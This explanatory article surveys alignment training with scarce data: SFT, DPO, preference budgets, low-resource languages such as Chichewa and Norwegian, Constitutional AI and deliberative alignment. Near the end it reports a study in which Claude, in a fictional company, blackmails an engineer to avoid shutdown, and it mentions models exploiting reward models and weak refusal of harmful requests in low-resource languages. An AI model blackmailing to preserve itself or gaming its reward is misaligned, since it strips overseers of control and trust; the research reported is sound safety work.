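# Aligning language models in domains with almost no demonstration data

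## What alignment training needs, and what is missing

Alignment training turns a language model that can only continue text into one that answers requests helpfully and truthfully and declines harmful ones. In the usual method, some people write example answers for the model to imitate, and others compare the model's own answers and mark the better one. English has plenty of both kinds of data, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have almost none. Many specialist fields have little more, because the few people who could write good answers are busy practising the profession. Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage with translated English data, written principles and grades from other models. Which of these can work depends on what is missing.

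### From predicting text to following preferences

Alignment training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge collection of web pages and books. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

Suppose a parent types: "My two-year-old has had a fever since last night. What should I do?"

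A demonstration is this prompt together with a complete answer, such as a paragraph that tells the parent to keep the child drinking, dose fever medicine by weight, and call a doctor at once if the child is hard to wake or struggles to breathe. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to reproduce such answers word by word, including any mistakes. Whoever writes a demonstration has to compose the answer from scratch, which requires knowing the subject and writing the language well.

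A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, usually both from the model, and a label marking the better one. If a parent asks about a fever, one answer might list the warning signs, while the other offers reassurance that fevers pass on their own. The labeler doesn't have to write anything, and for many prompts only needs to be able to read the language. For this one, the labeler also needs to notice what the second answer leaves out.

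A judge model is a language model prompted to grade answers. It takes the parent's question, one answer, and an instruction such as "rate accuracy, safety and clarity from 1 to 10", and returns a score, here 8 for the careful answer and 3 for the breezy one. People only have to write the instruction and check some of the grades. Researchers call preferences or scores that a model produces this way AI feedback.

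Preference pairs often reach the language model through a reward model, a second model that learns from the pairs to give any answer a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained theirs by minimising, over all pairs,

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, r the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The language model then produces fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where SFT left it, because a model that chases an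 imperfect score too hard will find answers that score well and are bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains on the pairs themselves and does without the separate reward model.

### From 13,000 demonstrations to a million

That 2022 work produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI trained it on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with human rankings, and 31,000 without human labels, which were used for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so each comparison took much less work than a demonstration. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

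More than 96% of this material was English. Even in English, prompts were hard to get at first. Users of the original GPT-3 rarely typed instructions, so the labelers had to write the first prompts themselves, and customers of the early InstructGPT models supplied most of the later ones. A language in which hardly anyone uses a chatbot lacks this source of prompts. Encouragingly, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its training data contained very few such instructions.

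A year later, it seemed that far less data might be enough. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 750 from the forums Stack Exchange and Reddit and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Human raters found LIMA's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and preferred LIMA to a model trained on 52 times as many demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge from raw text, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

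This result depends on an enormous amount of English pretraining and on forums where years of voting had already sorted good answers from poor ones. That limits how encouraging it is for small languages, even though a small team could write a thousand good answers in a few months.

Practice then shifted towards more examples and less human writing. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) analysed two leading open sets of demonstrations from 2024, Tulu 3, with 0.94 million examples, and SmolTalk, with about 1.1 million. Tulu 3 combines real user requests and older collections with prompts that GPT-4o generated to fill the gaps. Most of SmolTalk's conversations also come from models. The sets behind most commercial systems remain closed, so outsiders can't tell how typical these two are. Djuhera and colleagues found that Tulu 3 is 95% English and SmolTalk is 99% English.

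Model-written data ends the shortage only where a model already writes well. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* that smaller languages lack both native-written instructions and an aligned model fluent enough to generate them. *Pragyaan* (2025), which presents a dataset for ten Indian languages, lists three older options: translate English sets, fill in templates, or have people write and curate examples by hand. Translation is the cheapest, but it leaves traces in the text, known as translationese. People can write examples by hand where there is money and staff. In the Polish training set in *PLLuM* (2025), for example, people wrote or adapted 38,106 of the 77,574 examples. For African languages, according to *Sunflower* (2025), existing instruction collections offer minimal coverage and little variety of tasks.

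### How thinly the text is spread

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in base models, is the usual measure of how much raw text a language has. In July 2026, English made up 40.58% of its pages, Turkish 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). *M-GATE* (2026) gives much smaller shares for Tagalog (0.010%), Khmer (0.009%) and Maltese (0.003%), which works out to more than ten thousand English pages for every Maltese one. Twenty languages account for about 90% of the archive's text. A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its share. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) notes that some languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online despite having hundreds of millions of speakers.

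Text is also only one of several resources. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated text. Of these languages, 73.6% score below 10, and more than half of that group score zero. Another 2.4% score above 50. The paper also counts 1,073 languages that researchers have described as "low-resource" or something similar in titles and abstracts. These languages have anywhere from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion.

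Studies define "low-resource" differently. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, treat a language as high-resource above 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba fall in the low-resource group. The 0.1% cut-off is easy to check and a sensible default. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same percentages and classifies Bengali as medium-resource, but MultiJail, a safety test that appears in the same paper, classifies it as low-resource. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, instead count the words in a cleaned web collection, and classify languages with up to 5 million words as extremely low-resource, up to 2 billion as low-resource, and up to 100 billion as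 medium-resource.

A language's share of web text can be a misleading guide to how much alignment work it gets after pretraining. Korean and Arabic both have a smaller share than Czech, yet *M-GATE* places them in its top tier and Czech in the second, partly on the grounds that every leading laboratory does dedicated alignment work in Korean and Arabic.

### Four different shortages

A project can lack raw text, demonstrations, preference labels, or anyone able to judge whether an answer is good. These shortages combine differently in three cases: Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi; Norwegian Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian; and a medical specialty such as cardiology, in English.

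| | Raw text | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chichewa | Little | A few hundred by native writers | No preference stage in the main recent project | Many speakers, few trained evaluators; weak models |
| Norwegian Bokmål | Enough for good base models | No human-written set | Assumed absent | Native speakers; models that read it better than they write it |
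| Cardiology | Plenty, apart from patient records | Few by specialists | Few by specialists | Only specialists, at specialist rates |

Missing text is the hardest of the four to work around, because the later stages mostly bring out what the base model already holds. When Zamir and colleagues adapted a multilingual model to Chichewa, they assembled about 433 million tokens. Two thirds were English text and machine translations of it. The other third, roughly 144 million tokens, was Chichewa web text that they had cleaned and expanded with GPT-5. One Persian corpus holds 72.9 billion tokens, some five hundred times as many as that third, and Persian is only a medium-resource language.

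Zamir and colleagues could draw on Aya, an open project with 204,000 human-written demonstrations in 65 languages, including 688 in Chichewa. They added about 350,000 machine-translated conversations. Because 688 is not far below LIMA's 1,000, the number of demonstrations does not seem to be Chichewa's main problem. The language lacks a large body of pretraining text, and probably also a large pool of examples to select from, as LIMA had.

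Norwegian comes close to the opposite case. It has only about 5 million speakers, but research groups have already built several base models that write it fluently. What is missing is the data for alignment training. Samuel and colleagues found no instruction dataset written by native speakers and assumed that no preference data existed either. They used LIMA's thousand English examples to teach the question-and-answer format and a judge model to supply the scores. They could also hire five native speakers to check the outcome, a resource that is easy to overlook.

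Medicine has text and experts, but the experts' time is scarce. After a screening test and some instructions, InstructGPT's contractors could rank two poems or two summaries, and most of them could probably have ranked the two fever answers. But it takes a physician to judge which of two plans for a patient on blood thinners is safer. Comparing the plans is still faster than writing the better one in full, but it saves less time than it does for everyday prompts, because the physician has to work out the right answer before ranking anything.

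Several of these shortages can occur together. Mortazavi and colleagues describe Persian as "annotation-scarce" rather than low-resource because it has billions of words of raw text and many labelled datasets, but little coverage of specialist fields and little preference data. They note that a language can have all that text and still lack a reliable test set for identifying medical terms in clinical notes. They advise choosing a remedy based on what is missing, since collecting more web pages does not supply missing labels, and adding labels does not fix a badly designed test.

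Unlike the others, the fourth shortage can go unnoticed. A judge model can replace missing labelers, and there is decent evidence that this works in English. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers on 78% of comparisons, while crowd workers agreed with each other on 82%. That check was possible because crowd workers were available. A judge also has to understand what it grades. When Zamir and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-5, multiple-choice questions in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, accuracy fell by more than 50% from the English level. Scores from such a judge would be close to noise, but only someone who reads Inuktitut could tell.

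### Why the shortage is a safety problem

A model learns refusals and warnings from examples, as it does any other answer. The writer of the fever demonstration included the advice to call a doctor if the child is hard to wake, and the model keeps giving that advice after preference training because labelers mark its absence as a fault.

LIMA shows what happens when such examples are few. Of its 1,000 demonstrations, 13 taught the model to refuse all or part of a request. When tested on 30 sensitive prompts, the model answered 80% safely. It answered only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely, and did worst when the intent was implicit. The test was small, but a thousand examples clearly produced a capable assistant with inconsistent judgement about harm. These results were in English, which made up nearly all of the base model's training data.

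The gap is wider across languages. Aziz and colleagues gave three small open models from 2024 the same harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of them in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests on average, so they were still answering most ordinary questions. A developer who tested only for helpfulness in Swahili or Yoruba could easily miss the problem.

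Adapting a model to a new language does not close this gap by itself. The Chichewa project carried over safety behaviour from an English-aligned model by combining its weights with the adapted model's, but Zamir and colleagues doubt that this is enough for robust safety. They call for separate low-resource data on harmful requests, bias and toxicity, some carefully adapted from English and some written by local communities, because what counts as a dangerous request or an insult depends partly on where people live. Producing this data requires the same native writers and evaluators who were already missing.

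## Dividing a small budget between demonstrations and preferences

A team that can afford 2,000 annotated examples in its language or field could pay people to write 2,000 answers, compare 2,000 pairs of answers, or do some of each. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, carried out more than 1,000 training runs to find out which split works best. They worked in English, where they could vary the amount of data and measure the effect. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. Above that, putting more of the budget into preferences worked better, as long as the model trained on some demonstrations first.

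### The SFT and DPO losses

A loss measures how badly a model does on a training example, and training adjusts the model to lower it. For SFT the loss is

−log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the demonstration, and π(y | x) the probability that the model would write exactly y in reply to x. The loss is 0 when the model is certain to write y, and it grows as y becomes less likely. The only way to lower it is to make the demonstration more likely.

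For DPO the loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

The symbols y_w (preferred answer), y_l (rejected answer) and σ mean the same as in the reward-model formula. The new term π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from just before DPO began. Each fraction shows how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference during training; this study usually sets β to 0.1. Training averages either loss over the whole dataset.

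The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, even if the preferred answer remains very unlikely.

### How 5,000 examples matched 20,000

Raghavendra and colleagues mainly used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the experiments on smaller versions of both. They trained and tested each model separately on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and solving grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers against reference answers, and automatic checks scored the other two tasks.

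Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with each demonstration or preference pair counting as one example. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the budget. For instance, a budget of 10,000 with 25% demonstrations meant SFT on 2,500 demonstrations followed by DPO on 7,500 preference pairs.

The split between demonstrations and preferences mattered a great deal. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations. The pattern was similar with KTO, another preference method, in place of DPO. In mathematics, however, even the best mix was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

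These results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, which is rarely true. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, the researchers cite estimates from other projects of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They then recalculated the results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. After some initial SFT, preferences remained the better use of the budget unless a comparison cost much more than a demonstration.

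A larger budget should lean towards comparisons even when a comparison costs as much as a written answer. That is mildly good news for medicine, where comparing answers saves less time than usual. For a language like Chichewa, a team that can add only a few hundred examples should probably have people write answers.

### The cold start

When trained without any demonstrations, the smallest models barely improved on any task. Given enough preference pairs, larger models got better at summarizing and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this difficulty the cold-start problem.

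In one test question, a shopper is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 without showing any working. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, the model produced numbered steps, made a mistake in the second one, and then repeated a meaningless line over and over. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. Only the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs got $104.

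Some invented numbers show how DPO can appear to succeed while this happens. Suppose the preferred answer is a worked solution, which the base model almost never writes, and the rejected answer is a bare guess. Because the probability of any complete answer is tiny, it is easier to work with its logarithm:

| | Before DPO | After some DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −40 | −38 |
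| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −10 | −20 |
| DPO loss, with β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SFT loss on the preferred answer | 40 | 38 |

The preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 10, a relative gain of 12. Multiplying by β gives 1.2, and −log σ(1.2) is about 0.26. The loss has fallen by more than half, yet the rejected answer is still about 66 million (e^18) times as likely as the preferred one. Nearly all of the probability that the rejected answer lost has gone to other answers, which no annotator has compared. The SFT loss, by contrast, would still be 38, a clear sign that the model has not learned to write worked solutions.

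In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved how far the loss must fall before a model reverses its ranking of two answers. For the pair in the table, the preferred answer ranks above the rejected one only when the loss drops below −log σ(0.1 × 30), or about 0.05. Training usually stops well before that. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences, it had corrected fewer than 10% of its initial ranking errors by the time it began to overfit.

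Wrong rankings can't fully explain the cold start, because Chen and colleagues also found that SFT on the preferred answers hardly improved the rankings. A long answer also tends to have a lower total probability than a short one, whatever its quality. The demonstrations more likely help by changing how the model usually answers, so that its typical attempt is already a worked solution and DPO only has to make the better ones more probable.

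A small number of demonstrations is enough to fix the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues compared training sets of 10,000 examples that included 1,000, 100 or zero demonstrations. In mathematics, using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first improved results by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually. Lowering β also helped slightly in mathematics because it let the model move further from the base model's tendency to guess.

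### Demonstrations hidden in preference data

Training on preferences alone still requires someone or something to write the answers being compared. It is attractive to a team with few writers because comparing answers is quick. Each preferred answer, together with its prompt, is also a demonstration.

In the budget study, Raghavendra and colleagues used the best-rated answer to each helpfulness prompt either as a demonstration or as the preferred half of a pair. For mathematics, the answers in the pairs came from a Llama model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 demonstrations. Even the runs that skipped SFT therefore depended indirectly on demonstrations.

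Many developers use these hidden demonstrations by running SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the same pairs. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) runs SFT equally on preferred and rejected answers, to avoid revealing what the annotators chose. The reasoning is that SFT before DPO mainly teaches the content and format of the dataset, which both answers share. A team that has only pairs can thus get its warm start without commissioning new answers. However, using the same prompts in both stages may worsen results, as it did in early experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, who therefore kept the prompts separate.

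For a small language, the quality of the demonstrations hidden in preference data is the larger worry. If a model that writes the language poorly produced both answers, annotators can only choose the less clumsy one, and SFT on that answer would teach the model the mistakes in it. A thousand such comparisons may help less than a few hundred answers by fluent writers. The budget study did not test this because it used English, where the problem is unlikely to arise.

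### A backflip and a mathematics contest

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes a well-known experiment that succeeded without demonstrations. The researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but would have been hard to demonstrate by controlling the robot's joints. They watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the robot to score highly on that model. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright.

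People compared the robot's new attempts throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, using simulated labels, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The number of labels also mattered. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later tested the same preference-only method with 350 labels, which produced a single backflip.

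The more recent example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped SFT entirely. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check, and a fixed opening text that told it where to put its reasoning and its answer. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for being correct and for following the format, and training favoured the attempts that beat the group's average:

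A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an A_i of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of problems at the start of training and 77.9% at the end.

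R1-Zero was still a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and it did badly at writing and general questions. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues brought back several thousand demonstrations, written in a more conversational style, before reinforcement learning. An early version trained this way scored 71.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, up from 46.6% for R1-Zero. However, its score on AIME, a math competition, was lower than R1-Zero's, at 59.0%. Further rounds of reinforcement learning and SFT brought the final model to 83.3% on IFEval and 79.8% on AIME.

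The base model had also seen more demonstrations than the absence of SFT suggests. Guo and colleagues report that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and a lot of mathematics and code. Most of the text was in Chinese and English. A base model for a small language would have seen far less of this material in that language. There is also no program that can check whether advice about a child's fever is sound. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human annotation and kept reinforcement learning short, because the model learned to exploit the reward model.

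### Preference training from base models since then

Most results since R1-Zero support a short SFT stage, but there are exceptions. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.46% with DPO alone, 89.87% with SFT alone, and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. They ran each version once, so the differences may be noise. DPO didn't need a warm start here because there were only two possible answers, so making the wrong one less likely automatically made the right one more likely, which is not true of open-ended text.

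Feng and Pilanci (2026) found in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* that, for chat, DPO on ready-made preference pairs often failed to beat a large model that had only been through SFT, and needed such a model as its starting point. ORPO, a related method, depended less on the starting point. Its loss includes an SFT term for the preferred answer, so it trains directly on the preferred answers as demonstrations. But it scored below DPO in all nine of their main comparisons.

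The best evidence for skipping SFT in chat comes from reinforcement learning on fresh answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained base models to reason before answering, and scored the answers with a reward model that had learned from human preferences. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on three chat tests, one of which allows negative scores:

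| Training | Average chat score |
|---|---|
| Base model | −28.7 |
| DPO, no SFT | −21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no SFT | 15.6 |
| SFT on about 6,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 35.4 |

Without any SFT, reinforcement learning took the model past Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which scored 10.1. DPO barely helped, even though the pairs came from the model's own answers. Adding 6,000 demonstrations written by another model more than doubled the score. The gain for Qwen2.5 7B was smaller, from 29.0 to 34.7, so the value of a warm start depends heavily on the base model. All of these runs relied on a good reward model, which a language without preference data would not have.

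Developers who use SFT can still gain from comparing new answers from the model as it trains. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes SFT followed by DPO on pairs of answers repeatedly sampled from the current model, with a reward model picking the better answer in each pair. This beat both SFT alone and DPO on a fixed set of pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. As the model improves, its new answers get closer to the target and comparing them becomes more informative, while answers from the base model don't get any closer. Samuel and colleagues used this on-policy method for Norwegian.

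In *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of existing frontier models, a separate SFT stage quickly damaged the models' general abilities. The developers started with DPO instead, but kept an SFT element for tasks where the model still had to learn instructions or formats.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, suggests that a developer can skip SFT if the model already produces varied, well-formed attempts, some right and some wrong. If its attempts are too poor to grade, the model needs demonstrations first. In a small language, a native speaker can check this in an afternoon by reading a few dozen sampled answers.

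### How far the budget results carry

Raghavendra and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which cost almost nothing to train compared with annotation. An hour on a graphics card, rented for about $1.75, was enough to train on 10,000 examples. With much larger models, computing costs would affect the best split. The study also used only offline methods, which learn from pairs collected in advance, and the results from Ministral suggest that fresh pairs would make preference data more valuable than these experiments show.

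A bigger uncertainty is whether the 1,000-example threshold and the 10% share hold across languages, since both come from base models trained on enormous amounts of English. A model that writes Chichewa poorly starts further from a good answer, so it probably needs more demonstrations before preferences become useful. The study also assumed that suitable prompts were available, which small languages often lack too.

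None of the four tasks measured refusals separately, either. GPT-4o's instructions for the helpfulness task mentioned avoiding harmful content, but you can't tell from a single win rate whether a model declines the right requests. A team that follows the study's advice and writes 1,000 demonstrations still has to decide how many should be refusals, and LIMA had too few.

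## Written principles in place of human examples: Constitutional AI

A developer with neither demonstrations nor preference labels can still write down principles for what a good answer should look like. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a short list of principles to train a model to avoid harm, where developers had normally used tens of thousands of human labels. Their method began the large-scale use of AI feedback. Anthropic already had human labels for harmfulness, but Bai and colleagues left them out to show that the method could work without them.

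### Rewriting answers

The first stage produces demonstrations. It starts from a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it assists with almost anything. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The same model then receives a fixed instruction to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then receives a second instruction to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

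The original question and the rewritten answer make up a synthetic demonstration. The training data excludes the critique and the instructions.

Each principle in this stage is a pair of instructions, one to criticise a response and one to rewrite it. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 and picked one at random for each of four rounds of revision. The first round usually removed most of the harmful content. Later critiques could conflict. In an example about shoplifting, the model criticised its response in the third round for putting too little emphasis on the law, and in the fourth, under a principle about young children, for putting too much.

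The team had 182,831 prompts intended to provoke harmful answers. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest. Revising the answer to each prompt four times produced about 731,000 rewritten answers, more than fifty times the number of demonstrations used for InstructGPT. SFT of a base model on these answers and ordinary helpful ones produced the starting model for the second stage.

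The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions still improved on the original answers. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first, but small models did worse.

### Comparing answers under a principle

In the second stage, a judge model replaces people in comparing answers for harm. Suppose the newly trained model answers the wifi question twice. Both answers decline, but A suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password, while B adds a lecture on theft. The judge receives the question, both answers and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer but avoid preachy ones. It then completes the line "The answer is:".

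Say the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.15, with the remainder on other words. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2, and they serve as the label for the pair. If g is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the natural loss for such a label is

−0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g)

This loss is smallest when σ(g) is 0.8, a gap of about 1.39. A label of 100% for A would keep pushing the gap wider. Bai and colleagues found that graded labels worked much better. When they let the judge reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% for nearly every verdict, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. That limits the ideal gap to about 0.41. Without the limit, the model learned to give more extreme answers.

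The judge labelled one pair of responses for each of the 182,831 prompts, again using principles drawn at random from a set of 16. A reward model was trained on these labels and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used to train the language model with reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT.

Crowd workers rated the resulting model less harmful than one that had learned from human harm labels. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the workers who supplied the older labels had often rewarded evasive replies, while those in the new test had instructions to prefer answers that included an explanation. For example, when asked about the best career path for a woman, the older model declined to respond, and the new one recommended whatever career she was passionate about.

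Too much training made the new model harsh or led it to add stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help and is much quicker than collecting new labels.

### What people still had to supply

Bai and colleagues still used human feedback to teach helpfulness. They had 135,296 human comparisons, more than four times the number of prompts ranked for InstructGPT. They also wrote sample critiques and revisions to show the model the format, because it sometimes wrote a revision when asked for a critique, or the reverse. They expected that helpfulness could also be taught without human feedback, but did not try it.

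The model acting as judge had to be good enough to apply the principles. On 438 comparisons of English conversations, testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger models chose the better answer more often, and reasoning step by step helped them further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

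Writing the principles took comparatively little effort. Adding more of them didn't noticeably improve harmlessness scores, but Bai and colleagues expected it to make the answers more varied. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to choose principles, reduced a set of 58 to 15 that worked well. The models it trained still followed some principles much better than others.

### Trying it with a small open model

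Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B. This was a replication on a small budget, and a much stronger model did some of the work:

| | Bai and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained | 52 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Source of helpfulness | Human comparisons | Demonstrations written by GPT-4 |
| Writer of the revisions | The helpful model | Llama 3 8B, after SFT |
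| Revised answers used for SFT | About 731,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge | A base model or the helpful model | GPT-4o |
| AI comparisons for training | 182,831 | 5,000 |
| Preference training | Reward model and reinforcement learning | DPO |

The attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer, fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the model answers a follow-up question.

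Some answers ended by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the first stage. Many of the model's own revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and the model learned to repeat itself during SFT on those revisions.

Zhang calls this model collapse, the decline of successive models that each train on text from earlier ones. Each model learns from only a sample of what the last one could write. Suppose a correct but unusual verb form belongs in one sentence out of 10,000. A model that writes 10,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of never using it, in which case the form will be missing from the training data of a successor that learns only from those sentences. The successor also learns the earlier model's mistakes as if they were normal usage. The risk would be especially high for a language with rich grammar and little human text to add to the training data.

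The Llama experiment had only one round of training on self-written answers, so it shows the second half of this process, the copying of mistakes, more than the gradual loss of variety. Zhang concludes that small models may be unable to improve themselves, but one run is too little evidence for that, since there was no larger model for comparison and a filter for repeated emojis might have fixed the problem. Even so, someone has to read the synthetic demonstrations before SFT. As Zhang suggests, another model can do some of the cleaning in English, but a small language probably needs a native speaker.

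### Teaching a model to reason about the policy

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training data, but the model never trains on their text. It has to learn the rule about privacy from thousands of answers about wifi passwords and similar matters. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text directly to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

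The method starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. The developers give it a prompt and the relevant part of a written safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model that also has access to the policy filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and use what remains for SFT. For the wifi question, a demonstration would contain the bare question, reasoning that recalls the rule on unauthorised access, and an answer that follows it. The model has to learn the rule because the prompt no longer includes it. Finally, the developers train the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model.

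No person writes any of the reasoning or answers. OpenAI reports that its o1 model was harder to trick than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 was a reasoning model and GPT-4o was not, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the policy training.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for the model to read. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the document to generate training conversations, write answers and rank them. The document gives explanations where the earlier version listed separate principles, because Anthropic expects a model that knows the reasons to cope better with new situations. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is mainly for human readers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls deliberative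 alignment helpful but incomplete, and notes that different behaviours often need different training techniques.

There is some evidence that training works better when examples include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude, placed in a fictional company, would do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples in which the model behaved well in similar situations reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

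Another dataset had Claude advise users on their own ethical dilemmas, then rewrite its advice with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. This worked even better, but leaving out the rewrite raised the rate from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting step from 2022 evidently still accounts for much of the benefit.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained open models on synthetic documents about a written policy before training them on any demonstrations. In their tests, the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68% to 5%, compared with 48% for supervised fine-tuning in the style of deliberative alignment. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for comparable results, although on one model the advantage disappeared when demonstrations with reasoning were plentiful.

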